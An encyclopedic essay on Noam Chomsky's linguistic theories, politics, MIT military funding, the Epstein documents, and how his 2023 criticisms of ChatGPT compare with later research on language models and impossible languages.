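In *Aspects* Chomsky supposed that a child, like a linguist, has to choose between grammars. Many grammars fit the speech a child hears, yet children in the same community arrive at much the same one. To explain this, he proposed that universal grammar also ranks the grammars it allows, as his 1957 evaluation procedure did. A grammar was "descriptively adequate" if it matched speakers' judgments about their language. A general theory had "explanatory adequacy" if it showed how a child could arrive at such a grammar.

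His argument for an inborn capacity became known as the poverty of the stimulus, and his standard example was the formation of questions. From pairs like "The man is tall" and "Is the man tall?", a child could conclude either of two things:

- To ask a question, move the first "is" to the front.
- To ask a question, move the "is" of the main clause to the front.

Moving the first "is" to the front and moving the main clause's "is" to the front both turn short sentences into correct questions. The two rules give different results for "The man who is tall is in the room". The first produces the incorrect "Is the man who tall is in the room?", while the second produces the correct "Is the man who is tall in the room?" Chomsky based an argument on this difference.

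1. Children do not make the mistake that comes from moving the first "is".
2. They hardly ever hear a question that would show them the mistake.
3. They therefore did not learn from experience to avoid it. Something inborn makes them look for rules about phrases instead of rules about the order of words.

The first premise has good support. In 1987 Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama had 30 children aged three to five ask a doll questions of this kind. The children made many other mistakes, such as saying "is" twice, but never this one.

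The main objection is to the second premise. In 2002 Pullum and Barbara Scholz looked for the sentences that children supposedly never hear. They easily found them in newspaper text, and found a few in recordings of adults talking to small children. Julie Legate and Charles Yang replied that a few were not enough. In the recordings of one child, they counted 14 relevant examples among more than 20,000 questions.

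The objection does not depend on such examples. Amy Perfors, Joshua Tenenbaum and Terry Regier showed in 2011 that a statistical learner, given ordinary speech to a child, selected a phrase structure grammar over a finite-state one because it described the whole sample more compactly. A child who had already found phrases useful elsewhere would have a reason to use them in forming questions too. The researchers supplied the learner with both kinds of grammar, so they showed that a learner able to use phrases need not be born with a preference for them, but not that a child could start from nothing.

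MIT Linguistics presents the inborn principles as a conclusion drawn from how quickly children learn language and from the lack of evidence that they learn the principles. The study by Perfors and colleagues weakens the second reason, at least for the question rule, but leaves open whether more intricate facts of grammar can be learned the same way.

### From rules to parameters

Chomsky's 1965 theory left children with too many possible grammars to compare. Linguists kept adding transformations to describe new constructions, and each new kind of rule the theory allowed increased the number of possible grammars. Around 1980, and most fully in *Lectures on Government and Binding* (1981), Chomsky abandoned rules for particular constructions such as the passive. In his new theory, universal grammar consisted of principles common to all languages and a limited number of parameters, or choices,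 that a child settles by listening.

One proposed parameter determines whether a sentence needs a spoken subject. "Parla" is a complete Italian sentence meaning "he speaks" or "she speaks", but English requires the pronoun. Two other differences seemed to go with this one. An Italian subject can easily follow its verb, as in "È arrivato Gianni", literally "has arrived Gianni". Italians can also say "Chi credi che verrà?", literally "Who do you think that will come?", where English speakers have to leave out "that". If a single parameter controls all three, a child who notices the missing subjects does not have to learn the other two separately.

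This proposal was bolder than most of the earlier rules because linguists could test it on languages that had played no part in developing it. In 1987 Gary Gilligan tested it on a sample of 100 languages and confirmed only some of the predicted connections. A child might still settle the individual choices by listening, but each choice would determine less of the rest of the grammar than the theory predicted.

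### The minimalist program

In the 1990s Chomsky began to ask how much of this machinery was needed at all. He called the project the minimalist program. Its guiding idea, in the words of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Avram Noam Chomsky*, is that the principles of language may be "an optimal solution" to the conditions that sound and meaning impose. One operation, Merge, builds every structure by taking two items and forming a set from them. In simplified form, it builds the last part of "I wonder what she will read" like this:

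| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Merge "read" and "what" | {read, what} |
| Add "will" | {will, {read, what}} |
| Add "she" | {she, {will, {read, what}}} |
| Merge "what" again, from inside the structure | {what, {she, {will, {read, what}}}} |

Speakers pronounce only the first "what", but the silent copy after "read" explains why we understand "what" as the thing she will read. Merge therefore replaces both phrase structure rules and transformations. Since there were no longer transformations that applied to a finished structure, Chomsky dropped deep structure as a separate level.

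He also suggested that a capacity this simple could have appeared suddenly, after a small mutation in one person. The theory is simpler partly because it leaves the differences between languages out of Merge, which is the same in every language. The differences that parameters had described now have to come from the properties of individual words or from how people pronounce a structure.

### Politics

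Chomsky campaigned against the Vietnam War from 1965. *American Power and the New Mandarins* (1969) attacked the academic experts who helped plan and justify it. In *Manufacturing Consent* (1988), he and the economist Edward Herman argued that American news media serve powerful interests even without a censor, because they depend on wealthy owners, advertisers and official sources. Chomsky held that free expression must include people whose views we despise. He defended the free speech of Robert Faurisson, a French academic who denied the Holocaust, and the episode damaged Chomsky's reputation, particularly in France. Critics also accuse him of playing down the crimes of the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia. The anthropologist Chris Knight, who admires Chomsky's activism, finds that Chomsky's early writings do give that impression, although Chomsky never denied that atrocities occurred.

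### The dispute over military funding

Chomsky opposed the war from a university that depended on military money. He estimated that the Pentagon provided about 90 percent of MIT's funding, and he said of the Research Laboratory of Electronics, "I was in a military lab." He acknowledged the sponsors in his early publications. Wiesner, who had hired him at the lab, helped start the American ballistic missile program in 1953. In a 1969 letter, reprinted in Knight's *Chomsky's Supervisors at MIT, Professor Wiesner and General McCormack* (2018), Wiesner took credit for this but also described years of work to limit arms.

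Chomsky was also a consultant from 1963 to 1965 on a language project at the MITRE Corporation, which MIT and the Air Force had set up in 1958 to develop air defense and command systems. Knight (2018), *When Chomsky Worked on Weapons Systems for the Pentagon*, cites working papers from the project that name Chomsky as a consultant and describe its aim as making natural language "an operational language for command and control". As many as ten MIT linguists took part, and two of them told Knight that Chomsky visited MITRE, at least in 1965.

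Barbara Partee, one of the students on the project, remembered the official reason for it. In a nuclear war, generals would be underground with their computers, and it would be easier to teach the computers English than to teach the generals to program. She doubted that anyone believed this. The students chose their own topics and told themselves that defense money was better spent on linguistics than on weapons. Another student, Haj Ross, never noticed anything military about the work. Colonel Edmund Gaines explained in 1971 that the Air Force had paid for linguistic research to build command systems that could understand questions in English. These accounts are compatible, because a sponsor can have a military purpose and still leave researchers alone. But "weapons systems" in Knight's title is too strong for a project on English grammar.

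Knight also argues that the money affected Chomsky's linguistics. In *Decoding Chomsky* (2016) and *Contradiction and denial* (2018), he claims that Chomsky made his theories too abstract for anyone to use because he wanted to avoid military work. Chomsky called the account "complete nonsense throughout" and told The New York Times that nobody did military research at MIT in his time. He has also said that the military never interfered with academic work there. Chomsky's biographer Robert Barsky complained in a review that Knight offered flimsy evidence and ignored the linguistics Chomsky was doing. Barsky also asked how research on machine translation had turned into work on command and control.

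Knight conceded Barsky's point about the missing detail and answered it with the MITRE papers. They show that Chomsky advised a project with a stated military aim, though the project came later than the translation work Barsky was asking about. They are also hard to reconcile with Chomsky's denial, unless he meant only research on MIT's own campus or work on weapons themselves.

Knight's theory about Chomsky's motives is much weaker. Chomsky was already positing consonants that nobody pronounces in his Hebrew thesis, and he had the main ideas of his syntax before MIT hired him. Abstraction also did not deter the military. In 1965 Jay Keyser, a linguist who had gone from MIT to the Air Force, proposed a command language based on Chomsky's work, with examples such as "The bomber the fighter attacked landed safely." Knight could still be right about the later, more abstract theories, but he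 infers the motive and admits that he has no special access to Chomsky's mind.

In the late 1960s, Chomsky considered resigning from MIT over its military ties. He stayed, and later said that the Ward chair had "isolated me from the alumni and government pressures".

### Arizona

Chomsky retired from MIT in 2002, becoming an emeritus professor, and continued to write and lecture. In August 2017, when he was 88, the University of Arizona announced his appointment. He had visited the university regularly for five years. *World-Renowned Linguist Noam Chomsky Joins UA Faculty* (Harwood, 2017) describes a part-time post as laureate professor of linguistics, in which he would teach, give public lectures and meet students. He also held a chair in the university's program on environment and social justice, named for the donor Agnese Nelms Haury, whose estate supports the program. Several of the university's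 linguists had been his students or colleagues at MIT.

That spring, before the appointment, Chomsky had taught a course on politics and global issues with the geographer Marv Waterstone. It drew 250 students and, through a separate program, nearly 250 local residents. He had not regularly taught undergraduates for about ten years. He and Waterstone later turned their lectures into a book, *Consequences of Capitalism* (2021). Chomsky also made his best-known comments on AI during his Arizona years.

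### The stroke and the Epstein documents

A massive stroke in June 2023 ended Chomsky's public life. His wife, Valeria Chomsky, took him by ambulance jet to a hospital in São Paulo, where the couple had a home. In June 2024 TIME reported that he had left intensive care but had difficulty speaking and no feeling on his right side. A university spokesman told The Daily Wildcat, the student newspaper, that he has been on unpaid medical leave from Arizona since October 23, 2023. The latest confirmed news of his health comes from Valeria Chomsky's *Official Statement from Valeria Chomsky Regarding Jeffrey Epstein*, dated February 7, 2026. She wrote that he was under round-the-clock medical care and completely unable to speak.

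She was responding to the release of documents about Jeffrey Epstein, a financier who had pleaded guilty in 2008 to soliciting sex from a minor and who died in jail in 2019 while facing sex-trafficking charges. In an undated letter of support, signed with his Arizona title, Chomsky called their contact "a most valuable experience", though The Irish Times' *Noam Chomsky's wife apologises for their 'grave mistake' in Epstein ties* notes that it is unclear whether he sent it. In February 2019 he advised Epstein to ignore the press and complained of "hysteria" about the abuse of women. Chomsky had said that about $270,000 transferred from an account linked to Epstein in 2018 was his own money, which he needed help to move after difficulties arising from his first marriage. Valeria Chomsky also wrote that the money was his, and that Epstein had helped to recover it after problems with Chomsky's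 retirement funds. She said that Epstein had separately paid him $20,000 to devise a linguistic challenge for a prize. She apologized for both of them for not looking into Epstein's past, and said that they learned the full extent of his crimes only after his arrest in July 2019. However, Chomsky gave his advice about the press three months after the Miami Herald had published a detailed investigation of those crimes. None of these accounts implicates Chomsky in Epstein's crimes. In March 2026 Arizona's linguistics department still listed Chomsky as on leave.

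## Public comments on AI, and how they have fared

Chomsky's best-known comments on AI are about large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use these models to write answers piece by piece, choosing each piece according to the probabilities the model gives. Chomsky was criticizing statistical AI long before ChatGPT. He made all his comments before his stroke in June 2023, so they concern systems from that year or earlier.

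### Prediction and understanding, 2011 and 2012

At MIT's 150th-anniversary symposium "Brains, Minds and Machines" in 2011, the psychologist Steven Pinker asked Chomsky about the success of probabilistic models of language. Chomsky replied that there had been some successes and many failures, and that researchers were using a new notion of success, "approximating unanalyzed data". Peter Norvig quotes the reply in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*.

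He explained what he meant in an interview with Katz (2012) for The Atlantic, *Noam Chomsky on Where Artificial Intelligence Went Wrong*. He imagined replacing a physics department with a huge computer fed endless video of what happens outside the window. The computer would predict what happens next better than any physicist could. But physicists came to understand motion by thinking about cases never seen outside a window, such as a surface without friction, and the computer's predictions would provide none of that understanding. In the same way, Chomsky said, a program can approximate the archives of The Wall Street Journal ever more closely and "you learn nothing about the language". He had also thought that researchers in the older, logic-based AI were far too optimistic about imitating abilities that nobody understood.

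In reply to the 2011 remarks, Norvig, then Google's director of research, argued that accurate description has always been a large part of science. He looked through an issue of *Science*, an issue of *Cell* and the 2010 Nobel Prizes, and judged that all the work in them was more about modeling the world accurately than about insight, though he admitted he might be biased. He also argued that understanding speech is inherently probabilistic, because a listener has to infer from noisy sounds what the speaker most likely meant.

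One of Norvig's examples supports both his position and Chomsky's. English spelling has a rule, "I before E except after C". In a trillion words of text, Norvig found "cie" almost three times as often as "cei", in words like "science" and "society". The exception therefore makes the rule less accurate. "I before E" alone is right about 79 percent of the time, and the full rule about 75 percent. A table of all four-letter sequences could do far better than either, but Norvig conceded that it would give no concise insight into how spelling works. That would take a model that represents syllables, sounds and the origins of words. Chomsky's objection is a good one against such a table, but it is weaker against statistical models in general because, as Norvig pointed out, a model that represents syllables can also use probabilities and learn from data.

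### The New York Times essay

*The False Promise of ChatGPT*, published in the New York Times on March 8, 2023, a little over three months after ChatGPT's release, applied the argument to large language models. Chomsky wrote it with Ian Roberts, a linguist at Cambridge, and Jeffrey Watumull, then director of AI at a technology company. They granted that such programs could help with computer programming or suggest rhymes, and that machines might one day surpass human minds. But they held that programs like ChatGPT had "ineradicable defects" and could not lead to such machines. They said they feared that machine learning would "degrade our science and debase our ethics". Their concern was what people would accept as knowledge and moral judgment, and they did not propose regulating AI.

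### Prediction without explanation

In the essay, Chomsky and his colleagues mainly argue that these systems predict but do not explain. "The apple falls" is a description, and "The apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation also covers cases that did not happen: any such object would fall, and this one would not have fallen without gravity. They argue that a program dealing only in probabilities has no basis for ruling anything out, and can learn both that the earth is flat and that it is round. They consider the ability to say what could not be the case essential to intelligence.

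Some tests of small models support the essay's claim. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) compares the probabilities that models give to possible and impossible events. One model, Yi-1.5-9B, rated typical events above impossible ones at least 96 percent of the time. But when the impossible event involved a word related to the context, and the possible event was merely unusual and involved an unrelated word, the model rated the possible one higher in only 23 percent of cases. These experiments measure the probability of sentences, while the essay's claim also covers models' answers to direct questions.

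Mathematics is a harder test, because a proof shows that something could not be otherwise. Problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, often concern all whole numbers, and checking individual cases, however many, cannot rule out an exception. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In 2025 language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems with proofs in ordinary English.

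Systems descended from the chatbots of 2023 have therefore established what could not be the case, in problems that could not be solved just by extrapolating from examples. Chomsky's charge may have been fair to ChatGPT in March 2023, but it was wrong as a claim about a permanent defect in this kind of program.

Success at mathematics does not show that the models explain human language. Chomsky wanted to know why children arrive at the grammars they do from the little speech they hear. A system can prove theorems and write fluent English without answering that, just as most people can speak fluently without being able to state the rules they follow. The models also need many orders of magnitude more language than a child does, as Bowers and Mitchell (2025) point out in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't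 Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, want linguists to study the models closely, but even they do not think that the models have matched linguistic theory in explaining human language.

### "John is too stubborn to talk to"

The essay's linguistic example is a pair of sentences:

- John is too stubborn to talk to Bill.
- John is too stubborn to talk to.

In "John is too stubborn to talk to Bill", John would do the talking, but in "John is too stubborn to talk to", other people would be talking to John. Chomsky and colleagues suggested that a program "may well" get the second sentence wrong by analogy with "John ate an apple" and "John ate". Leaving out "an apple" does not change who eats, and we understand that John ate something or other. By the same pattern, the second sentence would mean that John refuses to talk to someone or other.

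On the day the essay appeared, a user in the MetaFilter discussion *Contemporary AIs "differ profoundly from how humans reason"* (2023) asked ChatGPT what the sentence meant. ChatGPT answered, correctly, that John is unwilling to listen to others or change his opinions. One right answer is weak evidence, especially since Chomsky had used the sentence in books from the 1980s on, and ChatGPT's training text may have included explanations of it. In *Caricaturing Noam Chomsky*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that scattered successes show even partial understanding, and asks whether we would say a broken clock understands time because it is right twice a day.

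Experiments on forming questions are a more direct test of the reasoning behind the example, which is that a program will follow surface patterns where a person follows structure. As Futrell and Mahowald recount, in 2018 McCoy and colleagues trained recurrent networks, an older type of model, to turn statements into questions. The networks learned a rule based on word order, like the one Chomsky said children never consider. In 2025 Ahuja and colleagues used the same data with a more realistic training task, and their models learned the rule based on phrases. Whether a network that learns from text relies on surface patterns therefore depends partly on how it is trained.

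### Impossible languages

Chomsky and colleagues also wrote that the programs learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". An impossible language is an invented one with rules no human language is thought to use, such as placing a word by counting positions. If universal grammar limits what children can learn, a good model of a child should have the same limits. A system that learns both kinds of language equally well cannot explain why human languages avoid counting rules.

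The essay linked to one experiment in support, by Mitchell and Bowers in 2020. They had found that recurrent networks learned to match verbs to their subjects even in partly reversed sentences. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, carried out the first major test on the type of model behind ChatGPT. They altered a collection of English text in three main ways:

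- **Shuffling.** One version puts the words of each sentence in a random order. Another uses a fixed scrambled order for each sentence length, and others scramble only within short stretches.
- **Reversal.** The sentence runs backward, either as a whole or from a random point on.
- **Counting.** "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" becomes "He clean his very messy bookshelf" plus a marker for the singular, which comes four words after the verb. In the normal version for comparison, the marker comes right after "clean".

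They then trained GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, from scratch on each version, five times per language. They measured learning by perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely pieces.

Differences were clear after about 500 training steps. Normal English had the lowest perplexity throughout, and random shuffling had the highest. Reversal and counting had perplexities much closer to that of English. In another test on counting, the models were better at predicting the marker when it directly followed the verb, but they also learned to predict it four words after the verb.

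Bowers and Mitchell argue that this result supports Chomsky. They think the hard languages were hard because they were random or needlessly complex. A scrambled order for each sentence length, for example, amounts to a separate language for every length. GPT-2 learned several other impossible languages almost as easily as English, and they think this rules it out as a model of human learning. Futrell and Mahowald, who were both involved in the 2024 study, reply that every altered version was harder than English, and that a model can be informative about learning even if it doesn't fail wherever people do.

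They add that people may not fail to learn impossible languages either. In a 2003 study by Musso and colleagues, volunteers learned an impossible version of Italian about as fast and as accurately as the real one. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025) cites the same study for a different finding, that the brain uses different regions for real and impossible languages. Both findings can be true if people can solve an impossible language as a puzzle without learning it as a language. Perplexity measures only how well a model predicts, so it cannot reveal that kind of difference.

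Tests on other languages have given mixed results. In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 on translations of the same sentences in 12 languages. In 11 of them, the real language had lower perplexity than all its scrambled or reversed versions; in Italian, swapping neighboring words made no significant difference. But Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had higher perplexity than English scrambled in groups of three, so perplexity did not separate real languages from impossible ones in general.

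Ziv and colleagues compared nine real languages with six altered versions of each, and the model favored the real language in only 28 of 54 cases, about what chance would give. It failed to favor the real language in seven of the nine languages, both for full reversal and for swapping the first and third words. The team divided text into pieces differently from the earlier studies and changed the training settings, which may explain part of the disagreement. Counting wins also treats a tiny difference like a large one, and swapping two words leaves most of a long sentence intact.

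Model size also matters. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with larger models in *Scaling Makes It Possible*. The table shows the percentage by which each altered language's perplexity exceeded that of its normal counterpart. The headings give each model's number of parameters, the values adjusted during training.

| Altered English | GPT-2 (0.1 billion) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
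|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 83.9% | 91.8% | 39.3% |
| Fixed scrambled order for each length | 58.3% | 36.6% | 17.0% |
| Marker four words after the verb | 32.9% | 13.2% | 1.2% |
| Reversed from a random point on | 9.9% | 6.9% | 2.9% |

The gap for counting almost disappears in the largest model. Random order remains hard at every size because there is no rule to learn. But the larger models had already trained on vast amounts of ordinary text before they were given the altered English. Jia and colleagues therefore tested how well a model already trained on English adapts to a distorted version of it, whereas a child learning a first language has no earlier language to adapt.

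"Equal facility" is thus too strong for scrambled languages, at least in most of these studies. It is much closer to true for counting rules, which better match what linguists usually mean by an impossible language. Even the normal version's small advantage in the counting test may have little to do with grammar. Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, objects that the study never compares counting with a rule based on phrases. The normal version's marker comes right after the verb, so it is easy to predict without any knowledge of phrases.

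*Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* (McInnerney, Storks and colleagues, 2026) isolated this effect of distance by training GPT-2 on artificial languages in which the last one to eight symbols give no clue to the next. The models learned all these languages almost perfectly, but took longer when the useful clues were further away. This bias toward nearby clues affects how fast GPT-2 learns, whereas universal grammar, as Chomsky describes it, limits what a child can learn at all. None of these experiments has found a limit of that kind in a language model.

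The experiments also depend on knowing which languages are impossible for people. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (Leivada, Montero and colleagues, 2025) points out that linguists have no solid theory of which ones are. Counting rules are absent from known languages, but that alone does not show that a child could not learn them.

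### Moral reasoning

Chomsky and his colleagues end the essay by claiming that the programs cannot reason morally. To them, moral thought means using principles to limit what a creative mind might do, and being ready to criticize those principles too. A program without principles may produce anything if its makers leave it unrestricted. In 2016, for example, users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist and misogynistic messages. If the makers restrict the program, it avoids every controversial question.

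Their evidence for the second is a conversation in which Watumull asked ChatGPT whether it would be moral to make Mars habitable for people. ChatGPT summarized the arguments on each side and said that, as an AI, it had no personal perspective. When Watumull asked whether its moral indifference was immoral, it replied that the people who design, train and use AI are responsible for keeping it in line with their ethical principles. Chomsky and his colleagues compared this to the defense of "just following orders".

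The conversation is poor evidence of what the model could do. By the essay's own account, programmers had restricted ChatGPT on controversial subjects, so its evasions may reflect their decision rather than a lack of ability. Many people would also prefer such restrictions. Bove (2023), in *Iconic leftist intellectual Noam Chomsky says chatbots are 'marvels of machine learning'*, a Fortune report published the same day, wrote that it was probably for the best that chatbots do not make freewheeling decisions. To test the claim, Watumull would have needed a model free to take a position and a series of new cases to see whether it applied the same principle to each.
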